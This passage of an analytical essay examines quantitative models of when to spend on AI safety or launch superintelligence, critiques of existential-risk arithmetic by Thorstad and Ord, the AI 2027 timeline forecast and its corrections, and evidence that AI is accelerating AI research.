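The answer also changes if the danger comes from introducing new technologies instead of having them. If doubling the speed of progress doubles the yearly danger, the total danger stays the same because it lasts half as long. If the yearly danger more than doubles, faster progress raises the total. With a good policy response, the yearly danger can rise much more steeply with speed before the total goes up. Using the values from the illustration, once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total unless the yearly danger rises faster than the fifth power of the speed. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this result relies on safety measures that guard against many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases. It would not hold for equipment that every laboratory has to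 buy separately.

All the results about policy assume that somebody balances safety against consumption sensibly. According to the new version, a slowdown can reduce the total risk only if a policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. Shulman thinks such failures are normal. The paper therefore turns his objection into an explicit condition but doesn't show that it is met.

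In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) describe the conclusion differently. They note that much of the literature assumes that stopping technological development would be perfectly safe. If risky technologies already exist, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and lowers risk. It is then more useful to ask whether AI is progressing faster or slower than the rate that minimises risk than to ask whether growth is good or bad. The claim that has lasted through every version is the modest one that richer societies will give up more for safety, which Snodin and Holness-Tofts had already called robust.

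Even that claim holds only if catastrophe means extinction. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck model disasters that destroy a proportion of consumption, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that in such models people will give up the same share of their income to avoid them however rich they are. If γ is 2 and consumption is measured in units of the level at which life is barely worth living, a society at 2 units would give up about 9% of its consumption to remove a 10% chance of extinction, and a society at 10 units would give up about 47%. To remove a 10% chance of losing half their consumption, both would give up about 9%. A model that treats an AI catastrophe as a very bad recession will therefore not produce a Kuznets curve.

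### Whose future counts

The choice of goal can matter even more than the choice of hazard equation. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch an AI far more capable than themselves. He is choosing a launch date instead of a budget, but the tradeoff is similar, since waiting leaves time for safety work while other dangers continue. He counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. An immediate launch then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

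Bostrom next lets safety work reduce the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Under his assumptions, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

P = 34 ÷ (35 + 1400λ)

where λ is the rate at which the risk falls (about 0.105 when it falls by 10% a year). That gives a risk of about 19%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people should wait eight months and then accept nearly a one in five chance that everyone dies.

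In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that this choice of ethical framework "trivially overdetermines the answer". Another recoded the model to measure the effect, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. The wait increased from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk of extinction would have fallen to about 6% by the end of the wait.

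Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the narrow goal as a complete view, and that it is useful to work out one moral perspective at a time. In earlier work on future generations, he had found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. To compare the two goals, we can keep his assumptions about safety progress and change only the planner's goal, to maximising humanity's chance of survival. The last column below comes from that calculation, which is not in his paper. It assumes a starting risk of 20% and other existential dangers totalling 0.1% a year until a successful launch removes them.

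| Yearly fall in AI risk | Best wait for existing people (Bostrom) | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | None |
| 1% | None | 79 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7.1 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 1.5 years |

The waiting times differ greatly, so the complaint about the framework is fair where the numbers are concerned. But in both columns, the wait gets longer and then shorter as safety work gets faster, because there is no point in waiting for work that achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough when it works very quickly. Bostrom draws attention to this pattern, which does not depend on leaving out future generations.

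The reader who recoded the model also found an error in the published table of waiting times. For a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, the same figure as in the neighbouring cell for an 80% risk. The correct figure is about 31.4 years. No conclusion depends on the error, but it hides the pattern in that part of the table. For yearly progress of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the printed waits are 16.9, 14.3 and 15.5 years, so the middle wait appears to be the shortest when it should be the longest.

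Other value judgements also reverse the advice. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best for existing people. If they discount future years of life by 3% a year, waiting 29 years is best, because the centuries of life they might gain count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. Bostrom points out that discounting can favour either launching sooner or waiting longer, depending on how much better that life would be. This dependence is hard to see without the equations, although the size of the improvement is still a guess.

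### When AI does the research

The models so far assume that safety research improves at a steady pace or becomes gradually easier or harder. AI that can do the research itself may break that pattern. Later in his paper, Bostrom separates the years before AGI from the period after it exists but before anyone deploys it widely. He expects safety progress to be very fast for the first weeks or months of that second period, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. He then expects progress to stay fast for about a year before it slows down.

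In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once AGI exists. If the planner can also choose how soon AGI arrives, it is often best to speed up beforehand so that the burst of rapid safety progress comes sooner. Much of this restates the assumptions. The best pause is short because the burst is short, and Bostrom chose the burst's length by judgement. Anyone who expects AI to help with safety just as much before AGI as afterwards has no such reason to speed up.

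His version with safety tests adds something new. The planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is and runs another test each time safety work has cut the risk by a further 20%. More dangerous systems fail more often, so the best plan is a rule instead of a date. The planner launches soon if the tests keep passing and keeps working if they keep failing. Unlike a fixed schedule, this rule allows for nearsightedness, Ord's reason for waiting.

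Similarly, a funder might do better to save her money if AI will soon make safety research much cheaper. The following illustration does not come from a published model. Suppose research becomes ten times cheaper in two years, money earns 5% a year, and progress is spending raised to the power 0.3. The funder can spend everything either now or in two years, but there is some chance that by then it will be too late for research to help.

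The answer depends on what the factor of ten multiplies. If it multiplies her money, each dollar buys what ten dollars buy now, and with interest she would have the equivalent of about 11 times her present budget. But 11 raised to the power 0.3 is only about 2.05, so waiting yields about 2.05 times as much progress and is better only if the chance of a usable later window is above about 49%. If the factor multiplies her output instead, the same spending achieves ten times as much. Waiting then yields about 10.3 times as much progress and is better if the chance is above about 10%. A funder who puts the chance at 30% should therefore spend now in the first case and wait in the second, even though she entered the same numbers in both.

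The gap between the two versions comes from diminishing returns. If progress were proportional to spending, the versions would be identical and both thresholds would be about 9%. The difference remains even if the funder can divide her money. With an even chance of a usable window, she should keep back about 51% of it if the factor multiplies money and about 91% if it multiplies output.

Both versions describe something that could happen. AI might mainly supply cheap extra labour, with thousands of automated researchers crowding onto the same few problems. The factor should then multiply money, because the extra labour runs into the same diminishing returns. Or AI might improve every stage of a project, so that even a small team gets ten times as far, and the factor should then multiply output. After Trammell's comments, Cook said he would probably model spending after a warning of AGI the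 second way, by multiplying its output by a constant. A constant well above 1 would strengthen the case for saving even before anyone entered a timeline.

The funder also has to judge whether there will be a usable window. For there to be one, AI would have to become good at safety research some time before it becomes too dangerous to control, or developers would have to pause, as Bostrom recommends. Neither version of the calculation includes a way for her to affect that chance. If money spent now could make a pause more likely, it would also make her savings more valuable, so that might be the best use of early money.

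## Mistakes found by writing arguments down and checking them

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook lowered the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05 for money spent after a warning of AGI. Trammell noticed that the value of spending after the warning, compared with spending before it, then seemed to depend on the unit of money. To correct this mistake, Cook planned to multiply the output of last-minute spending by a constant.

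Suppose the funder has $400 million. If the modeller counts in millions, the sum is 400, which yields 400^0.3, or about 6.0 units of research, before the warning and 400^0.05, or about 1.35 units, after it. Money spent late produces less, as Cook intended. If the modeller counts in billions, the sum is 0.4, which yields 0.76 units before the warning and 0.96 after it, so the same money now produces more when spent late.

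The ranking reverses because a lower exponent gives a smaller result for numbers above 1 and a larger result for numbers below 1. A model with only one exponent avoids the problem, because switching from millions to billions divides all its research by 7.9 and the modeller can rescale the other inputs to match. With two exponents, the switch divides early research by 7.9 but late research by only 1.4.

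Trammell wrote that his comments covered only what stood out on a quick skim. He still concluded that the model had "mistakes large enough to render the quantitative conclusions unreliable". He advised anyone who wanted to calculate a spending schedule to start from this model and go through the details very carefully.

Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after a warning, and that the lower exponent at least works in the intended direction because the model counts money in millions of dollars and the funder starts with thousands of millions. Both points are correct, but the size of the penalty on late money still depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. After the warning, the $400 million buys 4.5 times less research if money is counted in millions, and 25 times less if it is counted in thousands.

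The choice of unit also matters in Cook and Corlouer's test of a higher research exponent, which doesn't involve warnings. Research became cheaper in that test only because they measured spending in millions of dollars. If they had used billions, $200 million a year would have bought about a fifth less research.

A critic of formal models could fairly say that only an equation can contain this kind of error, because someone who writes "money will buy less after the warning" never has to choose a unit. Trammell's correction therefore fixed an error introduced by using mathematics, and it is weak evidence that mathematics improves on prose. It does show that such errors are easy to find. Anyone can change the unit and see whether the advice changes, and Dickens's model of a single fund also fails this test.

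The repair also exposes an ambiguity in the prose claim that "money will buy less." It could mean that every project achieves less, which Cook's proposed multiplier represents, or that the funder runs out of good projects sooner, which his low exponent represents. With the multiplier and the ordinary exponent of 0.3, a funder who has saved half as much gets 19% less last-minute research, compared with 3% less under the low exponent. The surprising result that a possible warning should make her spend faster beforehand may therefore no longer hold after the repair.

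### Why high risk can lower the value of reducing it

Verbal arguments about existential risk can also go wrong, including one about something most timing models take as given. Cook and Corlouer's funder maximises the chance that AGI goes well, but the model doesn't estimate how much that success is worth. David Thorstad argued on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics that it is entirely wrong to assume, as many people do, that success is worth more when the danger is greater. On the view he rejects, people who think reducing existential risk has astronomical value should try to convince us that humanity's situation is dire, and their opponents should argue that it isn't so bad.

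Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. A later version of the paper is called *High risk, low reward*. In the simplest case, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving n centuries is then (1 − r)^n, and adding up all future centuries gives

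expected value of the future = v(1 − r) ÷ r

That is 4 centuries' worth if the risk is 20% a century, and 999 if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. This raises the chance of getting through the century by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus the expected value of the future after it, which comes to v ÷ r. The cut is therefore worth

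f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are both worth half a century. Halving the 20% risk prevents extinction in one case in ten and saves an average of five centuries each time. Halving the 2% risk prevents it in one case in a hundred and saves an average of fifty centuries each time.

In this model, high risk doesn't strengthen the case for reducing risk by a given fraction, and it weakens the case for reducing risk by a given number of percentage points. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005 centuries when the risk is 20% and 0.5 centuries when it is 0.2%.

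Survival matters more if later centuries will be better than this one, but, contrary to the usual view, cutting risk by a given fraction is still worth less when the risk is higher. Suppose the nth century from now is worth n² times as much as the present one. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 present centuries, while cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth is worth 49,950.

Ord had already made broadly the same point in *The Precipice*. He noted that it is counterintuitive, because people who think the risk is low usually give that as a reason not to work on it. That argument remained common, although the derivation that refutes it takes only a few lines.

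### Cumulative risk and background risk

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied similar reasoning to published estimates, including Bostrom's 2013 claim that even a tiny reduction in risk is enormously valuable. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, the future holds 10^16 lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would then save a hundred million lives on average.

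Thorstad accepts the multiplication but objects that the 10^−8 refers to cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the billion years. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, the risk per century can be no more than about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15–20% that many people in the field estimate for this century.

Ord replied in the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the work Bostrom is valuing doesn't have to cause this fall in risk, as long as there is a small chance, "say 1 in 1 million", that risk falls that far anyway. He pointed out that such low risks occur in nature, since the nautilus has survived for 500 million years.

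Each of them got something right. How much this century's risk must fall depends on a probability that Bostrom's claim leaves out, the chance that humanity lasts the full billion years if it survives this century. Suppose that chance is one in a million. Raising the cumulative chance of survival by 10^−8 then requires raising this century's chance by a full percentage point. The hundred million lives are still at stake, as Ord says, but saving them takes a much larger reduction in this century's risk than "a millionth of a percentage point" suggests. Ord thinks the chance of lasting safety is much higher than one in a million. If it is 10%, a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point is enough.

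Thorstad's other main example comes from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who in 2017 estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion on protection against biological catastrophes. They assumed that this would cut the biological risk by 1% and that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. With the highest of their three estimates of the risk, saving a year of life costs between 12.5 and 50 cents. (Thorstad's table gives the upper figure as $5.00, which doesn't follow from the inputs.)

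The million-year figure leaves out background risk, the chance that humanity dies out in some other way. If the total risk is 20% a century, preventing a catastrophe this century saves an average of five centuries instead of 10,000. The cost per year of life then rises 2,000-fold, to between $250 and $1,000, compared with Thorstad's benchmark of about $100 for the best global health charities. If the total risk is only 1% a century, the biological programme costs at most $50 per year of life, which is below the benchmark.

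Ord saw no mistake here either. A million years is about how long a typical species lasts, and a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would alone raise the average above a million years. He was more interested in a point from one of Thorstad's footnotes, that Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk and the length of the future separately and multiplied them, even though greater risk shortens the expected future.

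An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose extinction risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.02% a century, so survivors can expect either 50 or 5,000 centuries. Removing this century's risk is worth one century in both cases. But an analyst who averages the two risks, averages the two lengths, and then multiplies the averages gets about 25 centuries. Cotton-Barratt warned about the same kind of mistake in estimating resources.

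Thorstad's third complaint is that many estimates assume people will fill whatever space can support them. In one demographic projection he cites, only 20 to 30 billion people are yet to be born. He also changed one input in Tarsney's model of space settlement. Tarsney assumed that people would spread at a tenth of the speed of light. At that speed, a stylised project to reduce extinction risk was better than spending on global health as long as that risk stayed below about 1.3% a century. If settlers instead take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, the limit is about 0.15%. Ord thought a planet's capacity was a defensible rough guide to its population, and that adding scenarios of permanent decline would hardly change the average.

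He also objected to calling any of this a list of mistakes, since Thorstad had mostly replaced one set of assumptions with another. That is a fair defence of Bostrom, and of Millett and Snyder-Beattie if they expect risk to fall, but not of someone who believes in a 20% risk in every century and also counts on a million-year future. The model shows that those beliefs are inconsistent, because at that rate the chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 10^969. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie had already written their argument as a formula, and a critic found the missing premise by building a different formula and comparing the two.

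### If the danger is temporary

One way to make those beliefs consistent is to say that risk is high now and will be low later. The EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry uses that name for a period of unusually high existential risk, and the time of perils hypothesis is the view that we are living in one. To add it to the model, let risk stay at r for N centuries, including this one, and then drop permanently to a lower level, s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

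f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s) ÷ s

The part before the plus sign is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than f × v. The rest is the added chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries, compared with 0.1 if the danger never ends. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4. (The draft of *High risk, low reward* says 160 in its text for the two-century case, but its own table and formula give 16. Like the wrong entry in Bostrom's table of waiting times, this slip is easy to catch because the formula is there to check it against.)

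If the danger ends with this century, the formula reduces to f × v × r ÷ s, so doubling the present risk doubles the value of cutting it by a given fraction, as intuition suggests. If the danger lasts longer and nearly all the value lies in the safe future, a higher r strengthens the case only up to 1/N, which is 50% a century for two dangerous centuries and 10% for ten. The argument that Thorstad criticised therefore needs two further premises, that the danger will be short and that the risk after it will be very low.

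Risk could also fall gradually. In the forum discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad told a critic that in most models, humanity avoids certain extinction only if risk falls exponentially or faster. Another participant later argued that anyone who takes a time of perils seriously must be absurdly confident about the safety of distant centuries, but withdrew the argument after working through the sums. Risk only has to fall in proportion to 1 divided by the number of centuries elapsed for the average future to be infinitely long.

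The table compares four paths, using Thorstad's method and Bostrom's limit of a billion years. The second and fourth rows are new calculations.

| Extinction risk per century | Average future, in centuries | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% forever | 4 | 0.1 |
| 1/5, then 1/6, 1/7 and so on | 58 | 1.5 |
| 20% for two centuries, then 0.1% | 641 | 16 |
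| 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on | 5 million | 167,000 |

In the second row, the average future is infinitely long if there is no time limit, but only 58 centuries long if the limit is a billion years. In the fourth, risk falls more slowly than exponentially, yet humanity has an even chance of never dying out. The main question is therefore how fast risk falls over the long run, and whether it keeps falling.

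### A new assumption to argue about

Thorstad doubts that existential risk will fall fast enough. Carl Shulman expects it to approach zero within a few centuries, partly because wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. But Ord estimates that natural risk this century is one in ten thousand and total existential risk is one in six, so eliminating natural risk would make little difference. Settling other planets would also protect mainly against natural disasters, at least at first. Closer international cooperation could help by making governments count harm to everyone. But India and China each already contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would have fewer than seven times as many people to protect as either country.

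He leaves aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period, for instance by bringing civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the remaining risks. This is a large omission for timing models, because many people who expect the danger to pass think AI will end it.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied instead that calling the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive is not enough, because an average over possible futures can be enormous even if the time of perils has only a 1% chance of being real. The table shows that a small probability is enough only if the safety that follows is extreme. A 1% chance of the path in the fourth row makes a cut of a tenth worth about 1,670 centuries, but the same chance of the path in the third row adds only 0.16.

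In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, published in December 2025, Thorstad answered that the extreme versions combine several strong claims, namely that risk is very high now, that it will drop within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and that it will stay there for a million or a billion years without exception. He saw no reason to start by giving that combination a probability of 1%, when one can invent any number of equally dramatic futures. He also warned that each appeal to a small probability reduces a project's advantage. If a project looks 10^15 times better than its rivals, a chance of one in 100,000 leaves it 10^10 times better, and doubts about ethics or decision theory reduce that further.

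Chappell objected that he had been explaining how averages work, and that Thorstad's paper had never argued that the probability was negligible. Thorstad had already granted in an earlier discussion that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version could be enough on many assumptions. Chappell is right about the logic, but it doesn't establish what the probability is.

So the dispute is now about a new assumption, which is progress. One critic thought constant risk was an absurd premise, but still preferred being able to say "I don't think this particular parameter should be constant" to arguing in the abstract. Others then debated how likely risk is to fall. One argued that if risk has recently jumped, a later fall is no stranger than a permanent rise, but conceded after a reply that they had overlooked the possibility that risk might oscillate. The debate hasn't produced agreement.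 In May 2025 a forum user was still asking whether there was a standard or convincing response to Thorstad.

The model also gives a reason to spend money on reducing later risk instead. With a 20% risk for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, halving this century's risk is worth about 80 centuries, while halving the later risk is worth about 640. Thorstad doubts that people today can do much about risk in the distant future, because each generation would have to make sacrifices for the next and has no way to enforce the bargain. Ord praised this part of the paper and mentioned his own proposal, a constitution for humanity that gives each generation a diminishing share of a fixed budget of existential risk. In the table, only the path in the fourth row would stay within such a budget forever.

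## Which inputs can be checked against evidence

Thorstad and his critics disagree about whether existential risk will fall over the next ten centuries, which nobody alive today will find out. Most timing models depend on facts about a much nearer period, and people can already check some of those facts.

| Input | What would count as evidence | Measured in 2025–26 | Would an error show in time? |
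|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the field and its funding | Staff counts, grant records, donors' wealth | Staff counts | Usually within a year or two |
| AGI's arrival date | AI's measured abilities and their trend | Length of tasks AI can do, pace of progress | Yes if the forecast is too early, perhaps not if it is too late |
| Price of later research | The same safety project timed with and without AI | Speed of AI research in general | Partly |
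| Returns to safety research | Progress per dollar as budgets grow | Almost nothing | Only if researchers agree how to measure progress |
| Chance of success | Whether powerful AI behaves as intended | Behaviour in tests | Perhaps not before AGI |

Cotton-Barratt took his inputs from a few colleagues, and Cook spent no more than five minutes thinking about some of his. Better evidence is now available for the size of the field. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of 40% a year. For technical research alone, he estimated 300 and 600, or growth of 26% a year. Dickens assumed 20% in his labour example, which was, if anything, too low.

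If it grew 40% a year, the field in his example would reach the required size in 14 years instead of 25. Counting researchers improves the estimate of the growth rate, but it cannot test his more important assumption, that the field has 1% of the labour it needs, because nobody knows how much is needed.

### The AI 2027 forecast

AGI's arrival date is the input that people have tried hardest to base on data. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. None of its authors considered 2027 the median date, but they argued that it was plausible and published a computer model to support this.

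The main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimated when there would be a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The simpler of their two methods extends a trend in time horizons, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR grades tasks by how long they take a human expert. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take an expert an hour.

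Lifland and Jurkovic started from a time horizon of 15 minutes that doubled every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland thought it would need ten years. Each gave a probability of about 40% to steady doubling and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, turned that description into an equation. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on. However many there are, they never add up to more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. With t in months, the time horizon is

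H = 15 minutes × (1 − t ÷ 45)^(−6.6)

As t approaches 45, the term in brackets approaches zero and the time horizon approaches infinity. After that the equation is meaningless. When titotal used it to calculate the time horizon for 2030, he got a negative number with an imaginary part.

The curve therefore reaches any threshold within 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by changing the initial horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

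The accelerating curve makes the forecast date less sensitive to the starting point and the threshold, as a simplified calculation without the forecast's other adjustments shows. Going from 15 minutes to 1.5 months of working time takes about ten doublings, which take 45 months under steady doubling and 29 months on the accelerating curve. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead adds more than 13 years under steady doubling, but only 15 months on the accelerating curve. The forecasters also disagreed about the threshold. Lifland's was about 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, yet the accelerating curve reaches it less than eight months later.

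The Reddit test moved the median date to 2035, because the new starting point strongly affected the simulations with steady doubling. So the forecast as a whole still depended on the data. But its early peak, which made 2027 look likely, depended mostly on the choice of curve and on the figure of 10%. Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for uncertainty in many other inputs, but kept the 10% fixed. With 5%, the limit would have been 90 months instead of 45.

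The model also assumed that AI would speed up AI research, and applied this speedup to every curve, so even the "exponential" one grew faster than exponentially. titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3–30%.

The forecasters preferred their other method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts with the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. It then uses the time-horizon calculation to estimate when AI can complete well-specified coding projects that take a person about a month. Finally, it adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps, such as handling more complex engineering. The gaps add about two years at the forecasters' central estimates, and the forecasters guessed the length of each one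 directly.

Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation never used it and instead ran on a date each forecaster had entered himself. The fit also depended on a guess that AI scores would level off at 2.0, compared with 1.5 for the best human. Lifland and Jurkovic tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the choice made little difference. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached the human score, so they tested only values that couldn't change the conclusion.

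Lifland replied that fitting the ceiling from the data gave about 0.5, although known solutions already scored 1.0, so someone had to use judgement. That is a good reason to choose a ceiling by hand, but not to test such a narrow range.

METR had only 11 data points for time horizons, and many curves fit them. To illustrate this, titotal drew six, each with a plausible story about which points to trust. Their predictions for when the superhuman coder arrives range from mid-2026 to never. One defender of the forecast said the forecasters had used the modelling to check that their scenario was consistent with existing trends, and had never derived their views from it. But if six such different curves all pass that check, it rules out very little.

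### Flawed models and unstated ones

Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve and agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent typical runs of the model. In a revised version, Lifland treated the 10% as uncertain. The medians for the two methods moved to 2029 and 2030, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was 25–40%.

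He conceded that the exact shape of the curve was fairly arbitrary, but still thought some acceleration was likely. He argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. He also thought the model was the least bad one available, and that publishing it let readers see where the estimates came from and criticise them. A critic replied that a forecaster who chooses both the curve and the inputs it is sensitive to by feel might as well draw the graph by hand.

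Another defender pointed out that people who reject a forecast still act on one of their own. For example, someone who stays in her job because AGI is too uncertain to plan for is relying on an unstated forecast that nobody has checked.

The exchange supports Lifland's case for publishing. An outsider with no special knowledge of AI could find the 45-month limit because the code was public. Nobody could have found such a limit in a remark that progress will probably keep speeding up. This justifies publishing a flawed model, but not believing it, and many of the story's readers would not have known how much the graphs depended on personal judgement. Lifland acknowledged that this wasn't prominent in the forecast, and that the same omission in other people's forecasts had frustrated him.

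### The same team a year later

The AI Futures Project later built a new forecasting model and began updating its forecasts every few months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The median moved partly because data showed time horizons growing faster than the team had thought. But Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one, because a new AI model had impressed him.

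By August the team was looking for alternatives to time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did, and people disagreed strongly about how far the trend would accelerate. Both points had come up in the dispute with titotal. The team now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, counting each doubling of the speed-up's excess over 1. Successive doublings take a speed-up of 1.5 times to 2 times, then 3 times, then 5 times. The forecast dates hardly changed, but the team felt somewhat more confident in them.

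The team also checked the original story against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that by early 2026 progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. They later raised this to about 75%. In November, METR published new evidence on how fast AI research was moving. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the story had predicted for five months later. They now all expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest among them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

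So the story's date looks much better now than it did in June 2025. The new support comes from measurements that didn't exist then, so it doesn't justify the 2025 model, but it does show that forecasters can correct an arrival date as evidence comes in. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours. In Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she explains that within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours and her forecast already felt much too conservative.

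The same measurement had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to separate the best models. The test was losing precision while the differences between those models were becoming more important.

Simpler models can still give later dates. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the AI Futures model to eight inputs, and his version predicted 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. For a funder using Cook and Corlouer's schedules, the gap between 2027 and 2032 matters less than the gap between either date and 2050, the median in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey.

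A predicted date that is too early is also easier to recognize as wrong than one that is too late. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 will know by 2028 if she was wrong, but someone who expects it in 2050 might learn of her mistake only when it is too late to spend her savings well. Cook argues that a funder who has saved too much can correct her mistake, but this is true only if she gets enough warning.

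### How AI changes the price of research

A funder deciding whether to save also needs to know how much more research her money will buy later. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

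METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty. A faster pace alone would not show that AI was the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the pace of progress had already nearly doubled in April 2024, which roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering. METR had better evidence about the cause, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers can't examine it.

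*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a measurement that Anthropic published in September. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from below 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the figure, and people supervised the work. The figure measures a share of the work, not how fast the work gets done. If AI did that 26% instantly and didn't help with the rest, all the work together would take 74% as long, which is about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed therefore requires AI to help with much of the work that people still lead.

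Neither measurement directly shows how much faster each researcher works. Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated this by working backwards from the doubling. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, and computing power for experiments has not grown any faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra rounded this up to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times.

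Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess that speeding researchers up about five times would double progress, and puts the AI Futures model's figure at about eight. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the speed-up it was then observing, or about 40 times if that speed-up was four. These figures differ because people make different assumptions about how much labour contributes to progress.

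Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic said its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR (2026) showed that this is compatible with two different situations. AI may make coding at least 23 times as fast, with researchers spending most of their time on other bottlenecks, or it may speed up coding much less while extra code remains very useful. Kwa, who did the analysis, concluded that each researcher's gain was plausibly more than twofold.

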